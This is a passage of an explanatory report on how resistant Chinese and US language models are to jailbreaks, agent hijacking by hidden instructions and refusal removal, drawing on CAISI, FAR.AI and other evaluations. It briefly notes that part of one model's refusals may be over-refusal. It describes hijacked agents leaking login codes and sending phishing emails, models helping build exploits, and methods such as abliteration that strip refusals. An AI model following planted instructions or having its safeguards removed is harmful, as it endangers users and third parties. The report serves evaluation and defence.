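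Some of the prompts were borderline, so part of Qwen3-8B's higher refusal rate could be over-refusal. It is also only moderately resistant to attack, as the response prefix results showed. Still, a distilled model doesn't have to refuse as little as R1's students do.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4).

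Besides jailbreaks, CAISI tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a task, such as sorting someone's email. All the tests took place in a simulated environment.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. Two news reports, Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, add details.

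| Behaviour | DeepSeek model | US models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Hijacked agent tried to leak login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent sent phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |

On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading US models were. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two presumably did no better overall.

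Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models' weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' services. This can only be true of the open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. DeepSeek's models therefore ran without the company's risk control system, while the closed American models may have run with filters.

That makes gpt-oss the most useful comparison. Like R1-0528, it is an open MoE model trained to reason, and it has no filters when someone runs it from its weights. Ticong puts the US models' jailbreak rate at 5% to 12%. If that range covers all four of them, gpt-oss answered at most 12% of the requests, compared with 94% for R1-0528. Filters couldn't explain a gap that size. The use of an MoE design or reinforcement learning couldn't explain it either, since both models have an MoE design and were trained with reinforcement learning.

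Safety training is the most likely explanation, but comparing the two models isn't enough to confirm it, because they also differ in size, pretraining text and many details of their reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's use of distillation is another difference, if OpenAI really used none.

CAISI's work also has a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance over "adversary AI". This is a reason to want independent confirmation, though the choice of test questions alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of 86 points.

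The choice of attack matters more. FlagEval's jailbreaks succeeded against R1-0528 less than half as often as the one CAISI used. CAISI's 94% is therefore the success rate of one effective jailbreak, and an average attempt would fail more often.

Hijacking may have a different cause from weak refusal. A hijacked agent often receives an instruction, such as sending an email, that would be harmless if it came from the user, so the agent needs to recognise who gave it. Distilling R1's reasoning into Llama 3.3 did not change how often the model followed instructions hidden in other material. OpenAI trained gpt-oss directly on conflicting instructions, but it was still weaker than o4-mini. Resistance to hijacking seems to need its own training, and a model that refuses harmful requests well could still lack it.

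### Whether DeepSeek's later models improved

DeepSeek kept using reasoning training and MoE designs, so if its models' refusals improved steadily, that would suggest that better safety training can overcome whatever harm the techniques do. Few tests cover more than one release, and their results conflict.

CAISI's 2025 tests show no steady improvement in safety. Of the three models tested, R1-0528, released in May, was the safest, and V3.1, released in August, was less secure. FlagEval's results do show improvement, with jailbreak success falling from 66.7% for the March 2025 version of V3 to 39.6% for R1-0528 and 25.0% for V3.1 with reasoning on. The two sets of tests used different attacks, which may explain the disagreement.

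In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the safety research organisation FAR.AI examined a much later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro blocked every direct request, but each of three jailbreaks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every subject. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

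The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and posted on social media. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro, so DeepSeek had not trained the newer model to resist an attack that was already public.

Struppek and colleagues sent their prompts through DeepSeek's own API, the service that lets other programs use the model, so any filters DeepSeek runs there were on and may have blocked some of the direct requests. In DeepSeek's own test, its filters had stopped most jailbreaks against R1, so either the API doesn't use the same filters or these jailbreaks get past them.

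V4-Pro's perfect record on direct requests is not clear evidence of progress from R1, which gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the plain questions in DeepSeek's own test. DeepSeek's test included subtler subjects, such as discrimination and ethics, where harmful requests are harder for a model to recognise than a request for a nerve agent. R1 might have refused most of FAR.AI's prompts too.

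DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro, also did worse than its rivals in a comparison by Ubicloud, a cloud company. It averaged 78.9 across five safety scores, compared with 93.6 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This comparison comes from a company blog, so it deserves less weight than the other tests. The CAISI (2026) evaluation of V4 Pro, published in May, covers the model's abilities and cost but not its refusals.

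DeepSeek has published the weights of these models, so anyone with enough chips could determine whether there is a trend in safety across releases. They would need to run every release from V3 to V4-Pro, without filters, on the same set of plain requests and jailbreaks, and have people check a sample of the answers.

### GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models

DeepSeek's closest competitors, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), have also released MoE models that reason before answering. US agencies accuse all three companies of distilling American models. If these techniques determined how well a model refuses harmful requests, the three companies' models should be about equally weak at refusing them.

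CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with American models and other Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It found differences among the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without filters, which makes their results easier to compare.

For the hijacking test, CAISI put each model in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents. It hid attacks in each kind of material to try to make the model carry out one of four harmful tasks. CAISI collected 31 public attacks and used separate practice cases to find the best one for each model, task and kind of material, as a real attacker might. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

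CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly adapts its attacks to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test was narrower than the first because it covered only one harmful task and one kind of material.

To test help with cyberattacks, CAISI wrote 30 requests that each clearly stated a malicious purpose, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without the jailbreak. The answers it gave under a jailbreak often contained less useful detail than those it gave without one, and the same was true in biology. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open models. This caution is sensible because, with 30 requests, one answer changes the score by more than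 three percentage points.

GLM-5.2 did much worse when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. On ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages, it never refused, even over as many as 300 steps. Security professionals do this work too, so answering isn't always wrong, but an attacker can get help by leaving out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

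Z.ai published no results of its own on jailbreaks, refusals or hijacking, according to CAISI, so outsiders can't tell from its reports what it did differently from DeepSeek.

There is less evidence on Moonshot's models. Ubicloud reports that Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Claude each refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench prompts and resisted every jailbreak in a fixed, ready-made collection. However, V4-Pro's results show that a perfect score on one set of prompts may reveal little about how a model will do on another.

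In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well the newer Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the network attack. The institutes switched off the filters on the American models they tested to measure the models' full ability, so the results don't show whether the public versions would have refused.

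Filters varied from test to test, which affects how far one can compare the rates.

| Test | Filters on Chinese models | Filters on US models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | Off | Off for gpt-oss, possibly on for closed models |
| FAR.AI on V4-Pro | Any that DeepSeek's API uses | No US models tested |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, refusals and hijacking | Off | On |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Not stated | Off for closed models |

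In the GLM-5.2 assessment, part of the American models' lead on biology may come from separate classifiers that block such questions. CAISI tested the models this way because it matches what people get when they pay for a closed model or run an open one themselves. That makes the comparison right for a user choosing between them, but it doesn't measure how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

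Censorship gives another reason to suspect that the developer's priorities matter more than its techniques. In a December 2025 report on an earlier Kimi model, CAISI described DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. When asked in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects, R1-0528 gave answers that agreed with about 26% of the government's talking points. DeepSeek had therefore trained at least one strong set of restrictions into a reasoning MoE model. The comparison with jailbreaks is imperfect because CAISI measured censorship with ordinary questions, and a jailbreak might bypass these restrictions as easily as it bypasses refusals.

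### Removing refusals from open models

An open model's refusals protect only against people who use the model as released. Someone with the weights can also weaken refusals directly, for instance by finding and removing the direction in the activations associated with refusing, a method called abliteration. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B and the two R1 students. All four gave more harmful answers, including the two that normally refused most. The method worked less reliably than it does on models that answer without reasoning, and it usually lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning problems by 5% to 30%.

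Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI removed the model's refusals to find out what an attacker could do with it. It continued the reinforcement learning but rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, a method it describes as highly effective. It then trained the model further on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It released gpt-oss partly for that reason, and it also considered how well the original model refused unsafe requests.
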